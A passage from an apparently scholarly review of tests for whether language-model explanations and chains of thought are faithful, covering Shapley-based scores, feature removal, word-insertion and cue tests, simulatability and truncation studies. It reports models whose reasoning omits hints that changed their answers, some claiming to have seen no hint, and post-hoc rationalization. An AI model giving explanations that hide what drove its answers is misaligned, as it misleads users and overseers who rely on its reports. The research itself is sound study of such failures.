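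The score uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. Here the players are the input tokens and the total is the probability of the next output token. The contribution φⱼ of token j is how much revealing it changes that probability, averaged over all subsets of the other tokens that could be visible. The average gives every subset size equal weight. The number of subsets doubles with each added token, so Parcalabescu and Frank use a small random sample of them.

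Next, they turn the values into ratios, rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|, so that contributions to different output tokens are comparable. An answer or explanation usually has several tokens, and averaging the ratios over them gives one number cⱼ for each input token. If c(P) is the list of these numbers for the predicted answer and c(E) is the list for the explanation, the score is their cosine similarity:

CC-SHAP = c(P) · c(E) / (‖c(P)‖ ‖c(E)‖)

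For example, suppose the tokens "eating", "hamburger" and "friends" contribute 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to the answer. If they contribute the same amounts to the explanation, the score is 1. If they contribute 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 instead, the score is 0.33. A score of −1 means that the tokens that made the answer more likely made the explanation less likely, in the same proportions.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon, on five tasks with 100 examples each. They prompted the models to explain without fine-tuning them on human rationales. On e-SNLI, scores for explanations written after the answer ranged from −0.11 for the base version of Llama 2 7B to 0.18 for Mistral 7B Instruct. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the base versions on this task, but the chat version of Falcon 40B scored lower than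 its base version, and scores showed no clear trend with model size.

These scores are low, but they are weak evidence about capable models. Eight of the eleven models answered 37% or fewer of the e-SNLI questions correctly, when guessing would get 33%. A T5-Base model fine-tuned by Wiegreffe and colleagues reached 90.81% on the full test set, so its explanations might well score differently.

### The self-consistency objection

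Parcalabescu and Frank also argue that most tests described as measuring faithfulness instead measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together. A typical test changes the input and checks whether the new answer agrees with the explanation, without examining the computation that produced either. A model could produce consistent outputs through two different internal processes, or contradictory outputs through a single one. They apply the objection to CC-SHAP as well, although they consider it a step closer to the model's internals, and write that "self-consistency is all we can get" for now.

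Their comparison of tests supports the complaint. On e-SNLI, the same set of explanations from Llama 2 7B looked faithful in 1% to 58% of cases, depending on how the researchers edited the question or the reasoning. If the tests all measured the same property, their results should not differ so widely.

The objection is right that consistent outputs cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, but behavioral tests can still show that one is unfaithful. If changing one word reliably changes the answer, that word influences the answer, whatever the mechanism. An explanation is therefore wrong if it includes the claim that the word has no influence, and we can tell this without inspecting the model's weights.

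Parcalabescu and Frank's claim that a faithful explanation must have a high CC-SHAP score is also doubtful. An explanation has to be grammatical, introduce its subject and perhaps say why the other choices are wrong. All of this depends on input words that may have had little effect on the answer. Because the score averages over every token of the explanation, an accurate explanation could get a low score.

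The score also may not depend on what an explanation says. Parcalabescu and Frank report that CC-SHAP was very stable when they repeated their tests, because the input contributions were almost equal even when the model wrote different explanations. They count this as an advantage, but a good measure should distinguish between two explanations that give different reasons when only one is right.

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied this at a much larger scale, with over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They prompted each model to answer multiple-choice questions and explain each answer five times. To save computing time, they measured contributions with LIME, which also hides random parts of the input, and a gradient-based method instead of Shapley values.

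Cosine similarity hardly distinguished the best of the five explanations for each answer from the worst. For the larger model on ECQA, with LIME, it averaged 0.087 for the best and 0.077 for the worst. When Admoni and colleagues instead compared the tokens' ranks using Spearman correlation, the averages were 0.318 and 0.051. They conclude that rank correlation is the more reliable signal.

A wider spread is useful only if it reflects real differences, but Admoni and colleagues chose the best and worst explanations by the score itself. Rank correlation also gives a swap between two unimportant words as much weight as a swap between two important ones, so part of the spread could be noise. The score also depends heavily on how contributions are measured. For the same model and dataset, the average rank correlation was 0.185 with LIME and 0.417 with gradients. When they trained models to improve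 the score under one method, the gain did not carry over to the other.

In their data, scores were nearly the same for right and wrong answers. Under LIME, the rank correlations never differed by more than 0.011 for any model and dataset. So, at least by this measure, a model's explanation is no more likely to draw on the same words as its answer when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

### Removing shared features

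Input contributions show which words matter but not what the model does with them. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) studies this with activation patching, which it applies to explanations written after an answer. The model processes the original question and a version with some words replaced so that the answer changes. Researchers then copy an internal state from the original run into the altered run. If this restores the original output, the copied state carried information that the output depends on.

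*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead removes parts of a model's internal state. It uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express the state as a combination of many learned features, only some of which are active at a time. The features often correspond to recognizable concepts. In Gemma-2-9B, for instance, one responds to Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet.

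The model answers each question twice, once immediately and once after writing a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues examine its state just as it is about to give the answer and list the features that are active in both runs. They then subtract the shared features from the state r in the immediate run:

r′ = r − Σ aⱼdⱼ, summed over the shared features j

Here aⱼ is the strength of feature j and dⱼ is its direction in the model's internal space. The test measures the drop in the answer's probability, Δp = P(answer | r) − P(answer | r′). A large drop means that the immediate answer depends on features that are also active after the chain of thought.

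They tested five models without fine-tuning them on human rationales. The datasets were LogiQA (logic puzzles), OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). They used only questions on which both runs gave the same answer. The table shows the average Δp across layers. The number in parentheses is the drop after removing randomly chosen features that were active only in the immediate run.

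| Model | LogiQA | OpenbookQA | ARC-Easy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.145 (0.068) | 0.275 (0.147) | 0.371 (0.195) | 0.037 (0.022) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.197 (0.034) | 0.282 (0.057) | 0.479 (0.088) | 0.124 (0.017) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.356 (0.035) | 0.597 (0.071) | 0.810 (0.066) | 0.123 (0.040) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.512 (0.178) | 0.589 (0.165) | 0.795 (0.189) | 0.160 (0.059) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.642 (0.172) | 0.798 (0.170) | 0.924 (0.178) | 0.169 (0.096) |

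Shared features clearly matter more than the random ones for the Gemma and Qwen models on the three multiple-choice datasets. Wang and colleagues say the random removals had almost no effect, but for Llama they caused a drop at least about half as large as removing the shared features did. The comparison is also not entirely fair, because on ARC-Easy Llama had an average of 13.5 shared features but only 5.2 that were active in the immediate run alone, usually too few to make a random set of equal size. The choice of layer also matters. On LogiQA, Llama's average was 0.145 but its highest value was 0.350.

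The experiment also shows that similarity alone establishes little. Wang and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the features in the two runs, a measure much like CC-SHAP but with internal features in place of input words. The similarity was generally high, at 0.914 for Llama on LogiQA, but it barely predicted the effect of removing the shared features. Among answers with above-median similarity, 54% had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected if similarity and Δp were unrelated.

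Removing features is therefore a better test of shared causes than comparing them. It is less clear whether a large Δp means that the chain of thought is faithful, which is what Wang and colleagues suggest. Both runs end in the same answer, so some shared features may only prepare the model to write it. The researchers checked for this by finding the features active when the model reads a single letter such as "B". Leaving these in place while removing the other shared features made almost no difference to the result. But reading a letter and preparing to write one may involve different features.

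A model that settles on an answer immediately and then writes a chain of thought to justify it should also have a large Δp. The features behind the early answer would still be active at the end, and removing them would lower the answer's probability. Wang and colleagues interpret a Δp near zero as a possible sign of such rationalization, but a high Δp does not rule it out.

The calculation also doesn't compare the features with what the chain of thought says. Wang and colleagues looked at descriptions of individual features and found that some features with large effects did not correspond to anything in the text. So a chain of thought can get a high score even if it leaves out something that influenced the answer.

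## Do the explanations hold up when the input is changed?

Researchers can also test a rationale by changing the question and comparing the model's new answer with the answer a reader would expect from the rationale.

### Explanations that contradict each other

If a model gives contradictory reasons for two answers, a reader who believed the first reason would probably mispredict the second answer. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for such contradictions in the 2018 e-SNLI pipeline of recurrent networks.

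They trained another network to generate a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. They altered each of the pipeline's explanations so that it contradicted the original. Sometimes they only had to remove "not". In other cases they replaced a stock phrase that annotators had used for one label with a phrase used for another. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously", which explains a contradiction, became "Eat implies sleep", which explains an entailment. The new network generated a hypothesis from each altered explanation and the original premise, and the researchers ran the pipeline on that hypothesis with the same premise. They counted an attempt as successful only if the pipeline produced the altered explanation word for word.

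One premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. The pipeline labeled the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow" as entailment and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." It labeled "The guy is outside" as contradiction and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search started from 9,824 test items and found 540 distinct contradictory pairs. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.51% of the test items. The true number is probably higher, because the search was simple and required an exact match. But three attempts to find contradictions by hand, without the backward network, failed.

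A contradiction does not prove that either explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that detects a dog in a photograph when asked about animals but misses it when asked about huskies. Both explanations would then be accurate, and the fault would lie in how the model processes the photograph. Something similar is probably true of their own pipeline, because the second network receives only the explanation. The sentence "Snowboarding is not done outside" therefore did lead to the answer "contradiction".

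### Inserting words that change the answer

A more direct test adds something that influences the answer and checks whether the rationale mentions it. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* on T5-Base models fine-tuned on human rationales, using the four designs that Hase and colleagues had compared. The datasets were e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE. The task in ComVE is to pick which of two sentences violates common sense.

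In one test, researchers insert a few words into a question. If the model's answer changes and the new explanation contains none of the inserted words, they count the explanation as unfaithful. One e-SNLI premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" because "Not all men are tall." When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer became "contradiction", but the explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention "blue".

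The insertions came from a second T5-Base model, trained to fill in missing words to fit a given label, and from a list of random adjectives and adverbs. Each source supplied four candidates at each of four positions in every question. The table combines both sources and gives the range across the four designs.

| Dataset | Items where an insertion changed the answer | Of those, explanation omitted the inserted words | Both, as a share of all items |
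|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The researchers checked 800 of the explanations for paraphrases of the inserted words and found none. No design was consistently better than the others. The pipelines did no better than the single models with separate outputs, even though a pipeline's answer can draw on its explanation.

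The last column gives the share of items for which a search found a failure, and a longer search would find more. Atanasova and colleagues stress that this share is not an estimate of how often these models' explanations are unfaithful. The middle column is more informative because it shows that when an insertion did change the answer, the explanation usually didn't mention the insertion.

An inserted word can also change an answer without being the reason for it. An odd adverb might disrupt the model's reading of the whole sentence, so that the new answer depends on some other word. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this but presume it is rare, and argue that an explanation should mention the insertion anyway. The presumption seems doubtful for words drawn at random from a dictionary, though it is more reasonable for a word like "blue", which conflicts with the black suit in the premise.

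Their other test builds a new question from the explanation. If the stated reason was enough to produce the answer, a question containing only that reason should get the same answer. For instance, a model answered "neutral" and gave the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When the researchers made "People are talking" the premise and "They are having a chat" the hypothesis, the model answered "entailment". The test found unfaithful explanations for about 8% to 10% of all e-SNLI items, although the researchers could build a new question for fewer than half of the items. On ComVE it found 23% to 40%. Some of the ComVE failures may be due to unfamiliar input, because the test replaces the sensible sentence with the explanation, a kind of text that never appeared in that position during training.

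Sia and colleagues use the logic of an explanation to rewrite the original hypothesis. If the hypothesis is "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is "The dog is an animal", the new hypothesis is "The animal is barking at the girl", and the answer should still be entailment. If the model answered "contradiction" and explained that A is not B, replacing A with B in the hypothesis should change the answer to entailment. This method avoids rewarding explanations for label leakage, since the classifier isn't given the explanation's wording. It assumes that the explanation gives a complete reason for the answer, so an accurate but partial explanation can fail.

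### Explanations that mention everything

A model could pass the insertion test every time by repeating the whole question as its explanation. The explanation would always contain the inserted word but would not show which words affected the answer. Siegel and colleagues pointed this out and concluded that a good explanation must mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones.

Suppose researchers make 100 word insertions and 20 of them change the answer. Model A mentions 16 of those 20 words and 64 of the other 80. Model B mentions 12 of the 20 and 8 of the other 80. A scores better on the insertion test because it omits only 20% of the influential words, compared with 40% for B. But A mentions 80% of the inserted words whether or not they change the answer, so a reader can't use its mentions to tell which words were influential. The correlation between mentioning a word and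 the word's changing the answer is 0 for A and 0.5 for B.

Siegel and colleagues also objected to counting only changes in the final answer. An insertion that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can change which answer is on top, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% might not, despite having a much larger effect. They therefore measure an insertion's impact by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before (P) and after (Q):

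TVD = ½ · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over the possible answers y

Their score, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), is the correlation, across many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It ranges from −1 to 1. In one example, the hypothesis is that some horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the premise gave a distance of 0.7, and the new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." This explanation is a poor argument, but it raises the correlation because it mentions an inserted word that had a large impact.

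The models tested were base versions of Llama 2. They were prompted with 20 examples containing human rationales, so they imitated human explanations without any fine-tuning. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter model when it answered before explaining.

| Dataset | Unfaithful by the insertion test | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

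ECQA has the best result on the insertion test and the worst on CCT. Its explanations are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words had any effect. Explanations in CoS-E are much shorter, which may partly explain the high failure rates that Atanasova and colleagues found on that dataset.

CCT still checks only whether a word appears, so an explanation that contained "joyous" but denied that it mattered would count as a mention. Even with a score of 0.411, explanations could also omit many influential words.

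*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 62 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Half were base models that imitated human rationales from a prompt, and half were their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers simplified CCT by using only whether the answer changed, as in the example of models A and B. This score explained 92% of the variance in the original CCT, while the insertion test explained only 6%.

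Larger models scored higher. Instruction-tuned models did better than base models on ECQA but worse on e-SNLI. Much of the difference came from length. Longer explanations mention more of both the influential and the uninfluential words, so training or prompting a model to write longer explanations could improve its result on the insertion test without making the explanations better at distinguishing between them.

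### Whether rationales change what the answer depends on

Human rationales seldom cite the accidental patterns in a dataset, such as the tendency of "sleeping" to appear in contradictions. If learning from rationales made a model rely less on these patterns and more on the reasons people give, its explanations would be more likely to be accurate. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* by fine-tuning T5, BART and GPT-2 models with 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained some models only to answer, and others to answer and then give a human-written rationale.

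To find the accidental patterns, they calculated which words appeared with which labels more often than chance would explain. They then collected "hard" test items, in which such a word appears with a different label. A model that relied on a word like "sleeping" would get these wrong. They also used two outside test sets, one of sentence pairs that share words or structure in misleading ways and one of pairs that people edited to change the label.

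Rationales helped some models when training data was scarce. With 1,000 e-SNLI examples, they raised BART-Large's accuracy on the hard items by 2.04 points (standard error 0.91). Shuffling the rationales, so that each was paired with the wrong example, lowered accuracy by 2.51 points instead (standard error 1.60). The benefit of the rationales therefore came from their content and not just from the extra text.

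With more data, the effect often reversed. BART-Base lost 4.5 points on the hard items when trained on 10,000 examples with rationales. T5-Base lost between 1.7 and 3.5 points at every training size from 2,500 to 100,000 examples. BART-Large did not get worse. The hard set has only 333 items, so 4.5 points is about 15 items, although Ross and colleagues averaged over five training runs. On commonsense questions, most changes on the hard items were no larger than the standard errors.

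T5-Base relied more on telltale words after learning to explain, at least by Ross and colleagues' measure. Their results count against the hope that a model will use human reasons just because it learns to write them. However, they measured the model's answers and did not examine the rationales it generated.

### Planted cues and reasoning models

Researchers can also add a misleading cue to the prompt. Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this test in 2023, for models that write a chain of thought. As Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe it, the researcher adds a cue such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X". If the model switches its answer to X and its explanation does not report using the cue, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues found that such cues shifted answers substantially, but the written reasoning did not mention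 them.

Later work applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared reasoning versions of Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek with seven ordinary models. The ordinary models rarely mentioned the cue. The reasoning models did so more often, but the rate varied greatly with the kind of cue. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), researchers have also documented reasoning models writing that they saw no hints in the question while demonstrably using one.

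*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) moved the hint from the question into the model's own reasoning. The researchers inserted a thought such as "I should avoid Lincoln" and checked whether the model followed it and whether it disclosed this. The hints worked. DeepSeek-R1's hit rate, which was 99.7% without a hint, fell to 43.6% with plausible hints and 26.4% with extreme ones. The disclosure rates were much lower than a faithful explanation would require:

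| Model | Plausible hints | Extreme hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, disclosed extreme hints in 17.9% of cases. These figures measure what the model reports afterwards, since anyone who could read the reasoning would have seen the hint there. The model also did not produce these thoughts itself, and a model might report its own thoughts more readily. The drop from plausible to extreme hints is harder to dismiss, because disclosure was lowest for the influences a user would most want to know about.

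*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is right if faithfulness comes in degrees. A model might find two answers about equally good and choose between them based on the professor's opinion. Its reasoning could accurately describe how it narrowed the choice to two and still omit that opinion. But a user who wants to know why the model chose its answer would still be missing the deciding factor.

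Cue tests also work only when the cue changes the answer, and newer models increasingly ignore cues. Mayne and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 showed signs of reliably ignoring them and that Anthropic stopped using the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ignoring a cue such as a professor's opinion makes a model more robust, but it is not evidence that the model would disclose a different influence that did change its answer.

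### Predicting answers to related questions

Another approach is to use the explanation to predict the model's answers to new questions. Hase and colleagues had asked a simulator to predict the answer that the explanation was about, which made leakage such a problem. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) instead asked people to predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation described the model correctly, even though the answer about penguins is false.

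The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without fine-tuning them on human rationales. For each explanation, a language model wrote several related questions, and people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. The researchers dropped questions with no implied answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model that gave the explanation also gave the implied answer. A second score, generality, is higher when these questions are more varied, because an explanation is more useful if it applies to many cases.

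In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. The explanation is sensible, and a reader would infer from it that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered that it is not.

Precision was about 80% on questions with two possible answers. Writing the explanation before the answer did not raise it much. Precision did not correlate with how much people liked an explanation, so training on human approval may not improve it. To check the method, the researchers forced the models to explain the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

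It's hard to tell whether 80% is good without knowing how well people would have done with no explanation. Mayne and colleagues added this baseline in their February 2026 study of 18 prompted models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A predictor, which is another language model, sees the original question, the model's answer to it and a related question. It predicts the answer to the related question once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalized simulatability gain:

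NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

One measure of an explanation is the share of a predictor's errors that it removes, after subtracting any new errors it causes. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictor's accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%, so they removed a net 34.7% of its errors.

The researchers made related questions by pairing real records that differed in at most two respects, rather than writing the questions themselves or inserting random words. One pair might describe two patients who are alike except for age. The 7,000 pairs came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and five models served as predictors.

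Explanations helped for all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. It rose with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible argument for the same answer would help as much. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows NSG for the top three models in each family.

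| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations helped more than an outsider's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and none of the confidence intervals included zero. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. It probably is, although the knowledge could come from training rather than from any ability to observe their own computation. But an outsider's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was how models in general tend to judge such cases. Swapping in a human explanation of the same answer would be a useful test of a model fine-tuned on human rationales. If it helped just as much, the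 model's own explanation would contain no detectable information about that particular model.

The averages also hide failures. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations egregiously unfaithful, but their count includes any cases in which the predictors would have been wrong without them. On the moral dilemmas, average NSG was only 6.0%, and for one Gemma model it was −30.4%, so its explanations made predictions much worse.

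### Why both results can be true

The cue experiments found that models' explanations often leave out what changed their answers, while Mayne and colleagues found that explanations help predict answers. These findings are compatible because the tests vary different things. Suppose a model's diagnosis depends on the patient's age, the type of chest pain and a note in the prompt with a professor's opinion, but its explanation mentions only the age and the pain. This explanation helps an observer predict diagnoses for patients of other ages, and the omission doesn't make those predictions worse if the note is the same in every prompt. A cue test would count the same explanation as a failure because it varies only the note.

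The tests also use different cases. A cue test counts only cases in which an illegitimate influence changed the answer, whereas NSG averages over ordinary differences between records, most of which are legitimate reasons for a different answer. An explanation that gives only partial information can still raise NSG. Even with explanations, the predictors were wrong about 18% to 30% of the time, so the explanations could have omitted many influences.

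In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, although the numbers were still equal. Sex had affected the decision, but the explanation didn't mention it. Cue tests look for the same kind of omission, but in those tests researchers insert the cue deliberately.

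Such omissions were not typical of sensitive attributes in the study. In the income dataset, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make an egregious failure more likely, while changing education or occupation did. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that the models struggled to describe complicated judgments and were not hiding bias. But the models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport, and they say it is still unknown how the results relate to cases where a model does have one. The low rate at which models disclosed extreme hints is a reason not to assume that explanations would be equally helpful in those cases.

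## Does changing the explanation change the answer?

If a rationale causes an answer, changing the rationale but not the question should change the answer. Researchers test this by editing the rationale and having the model answer from the new text. The test works only for explain-first models and pipelines, where the rationale comes before the answer. Most of the evidence comes from models prompted or trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step, and little from models fine-tuned on human rationales.

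### Five ways to change a rationale

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example of a model solving a word problem about someone who has 5 apples. The model writes, "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." The table shows five common changes applied to this rationale.

| Change | New rationale | Answer if the rationale drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | "She buys 3 more apples." | Often changes, because the sum is missing |
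| Insert an error | "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12." | 12 |
| Paraphrase it | "With another 3 apples, she has 8." | Still 8 |
| Replace it with filler | "..." | No more accurate than with no rationale |
| Substitute a rationale for another answer | "She gives away 3 apples. Total = 5 − 3 = 2." | 2 |

Inserting an error and substituting another rationale are the most informative changes, because a model that relies on the explanation should then give a specific new answer. A model merely confused by the edit could give any answer, but would be unlikely to give that one. PINTO used a weaker kind of substitution, taking the rationale from a different question.

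Paraphrasing the explanation reveals little by itself, because the answer should stay at 8 if the model follows the reasoning and will also stay at 8 if the model ignores it completely. If the answer changes, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss.

### Tests on prompted assistants

Much of this work follows *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers studied a 175-billion-parameter assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. They prompted it to reason step by step on eight multiple-choice tasks and collected 100 chains of thought for each question.

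They cut each chain short after every sentence and asked for an answer each time. They then plotted how often this answer matched the original against how much of the reasoning remained. The area over this curve (AOC) is 0 if cutting the reasoning never changes the answer, and larger when the answer changes more often. In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the assistant continued reasoning from there. The table shows five of the tasks.

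| Task | AOC, cut short | AOC, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The full reasoning changed the assistant's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the school science tasks. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the assistant calculated 6%, which was not one of the choices, and picked 4.67%. It clearly used the altered number, because it did not pick 7.2%, which was correct and also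 slightly closer to 6%.

Reasoning can change answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one point, so it must have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

The filler test instead checked whether a chain of thought helps only because the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, whatever they contain. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, some as long as the longest chain of thought for that question, and found no gain in accuracy. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, so the benefit probably didn't come from information hidden in the wording either.

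Later researchers often use filler to test whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all. For example, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replaces the whole chain of thought with a single "..." and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. Results from the two versions are not comparable. The choice of test can change the result even within one study. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies all four of Lanham and colleagues' tests across languages, and one of its main estimates is positive when the reasoning is cut short but negative when filler replaces it.

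Lanham and colleagues also compared assistants of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. The result shows that the larger model needed its reasoning less, but an unnecessary explanation can still be accurate. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning produced after a conclusion may be faithful.

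### Separating the effects of question and rationale

When a question changes, the rationale usually changes too, and either change could affect the answer. Causal mediation analysis separates the two effects by combining the question from one case with the rationale from the other. Let p(x, r) be the probability of answer A given question x and rationale r. The original question and rationale are x₀ and r₀, and the changed question and its rationale are x₁ and r₁.

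For example, x₀ might be "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" and A might be "no". Replacing Vulcan with Neptune, the Roman god of the sea, gives x₁. Suppose that

p(x₀, r₀) = 0.90

p(x₀, r₁) = 0.80

p(x₁, r₁) = 0.30

The total effect of changing the question is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Changing only the rationale lowers the probability by 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, which is the part of the effect that passes through the rationale. The other 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 comes from changing the question while the rationale stays the same, so five-sixths of the effect is direct.

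However, the split can depend on whether the question or the rationale changes first. Suppose the model is given the Neptune question with the Vulcan rationale, and p(x₁, r₀) = 0.60. Changing the question alone then lowers the probability by only 0.30. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which analyzes sequences of actions by AI agents, defines the direct effect as the effect of changing the question alone, and the mediated effect as the rest of the total. By that definition, the rationale accounts for 0.30 of the effect instead of 0.10, because the model responds more strongly to the rationale when the question has changed as well.

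The Poseidon question comes from *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024), which applied mediation analysis to twelve language models. The indirect effect was the drop in accuracy when a model received the original question with the changed question's rationale. The direct effect was the drop when it received the changed question with the original rationale. These two effects need not add up to the total effect. The table gives results, in percentage points, for two models that wrote their own reasoning from a prompt.

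| Model | StrategyQA, indirect | StrategyQA, direct | GSM8K, indirect | GSM8K, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15.3 | 9.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 40.0 | 22.2 | 21.0 | 30.0 |

On StrategyQA, GPT-4's answers depended on the rationale more than ChatGPT's did, but on arithmetic they depended on it less. Paul and colleagues found that in its arithmetic responses, GPT-4 often labeled the substituted steps as wrong and wrote correct ones. This lowered its indirect effect, although a careful reader would also check the reasoning.

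The substitution has a similar problem on StrategyQA. A person who reads about Neptune and is then asked about Vulcan should ignore the irrelevant passage. A model that ignores it gets a low indirect effect, even if it would have relied on a relevant rationale.

Scores also depended on which model wrote the rationales. When GPT-4 wrote them, ChatGPT's indirect effect on StrategyQA fell from 15.3 to 2.6 points and its direct effect rose from 9.1 to 13.6. In the same setting, the base 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an indirect effect of 27.5 points on GSM8K, while the chat version, trained with human feedback (RLHF), had 1.4. Paul and colleagues suggest that such training may discourage faithful reasoning. But ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, had an indirect effect of 57.8 points on the same test, so this can't be a general rule.

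### Training a model to follow its rationale

Paul and colleagues then tried to make small models rely more on their rationales. Their method, FRODO, uses one model to write the rationale and a second to answer the question. They used examples from a larger language model to train the first model to prefer correct rationales over irrelevant ones and ones that lead to a different answer. The second model sees both the question and the rationale, so it can still answer directly from the question.

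Training for the second model combines three losses. The first, −log P(y | x, r), is the ordinary loss for giving the correct answer y with the correct rationale r. The second, −log P(y′ | x, r′), trains the model to give the wrong answer y′ when the rationale r′ supports it. The third is meant to keep the model's score for y higher with r than with r′ by a fixed margin. SCOTT had earlier used an objective similar to the second loss.

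With T5 models of 3 billion parameters, FRODO reached 82.1% accuracy on StrategyQA, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on rationales from a larger model. Its indirect effect on that dataset was 39.9 points, compared with 32.2. On QuaRel, a set of questions about physical relationships, the indirect effects were closer, at 31.2 and 29.2.

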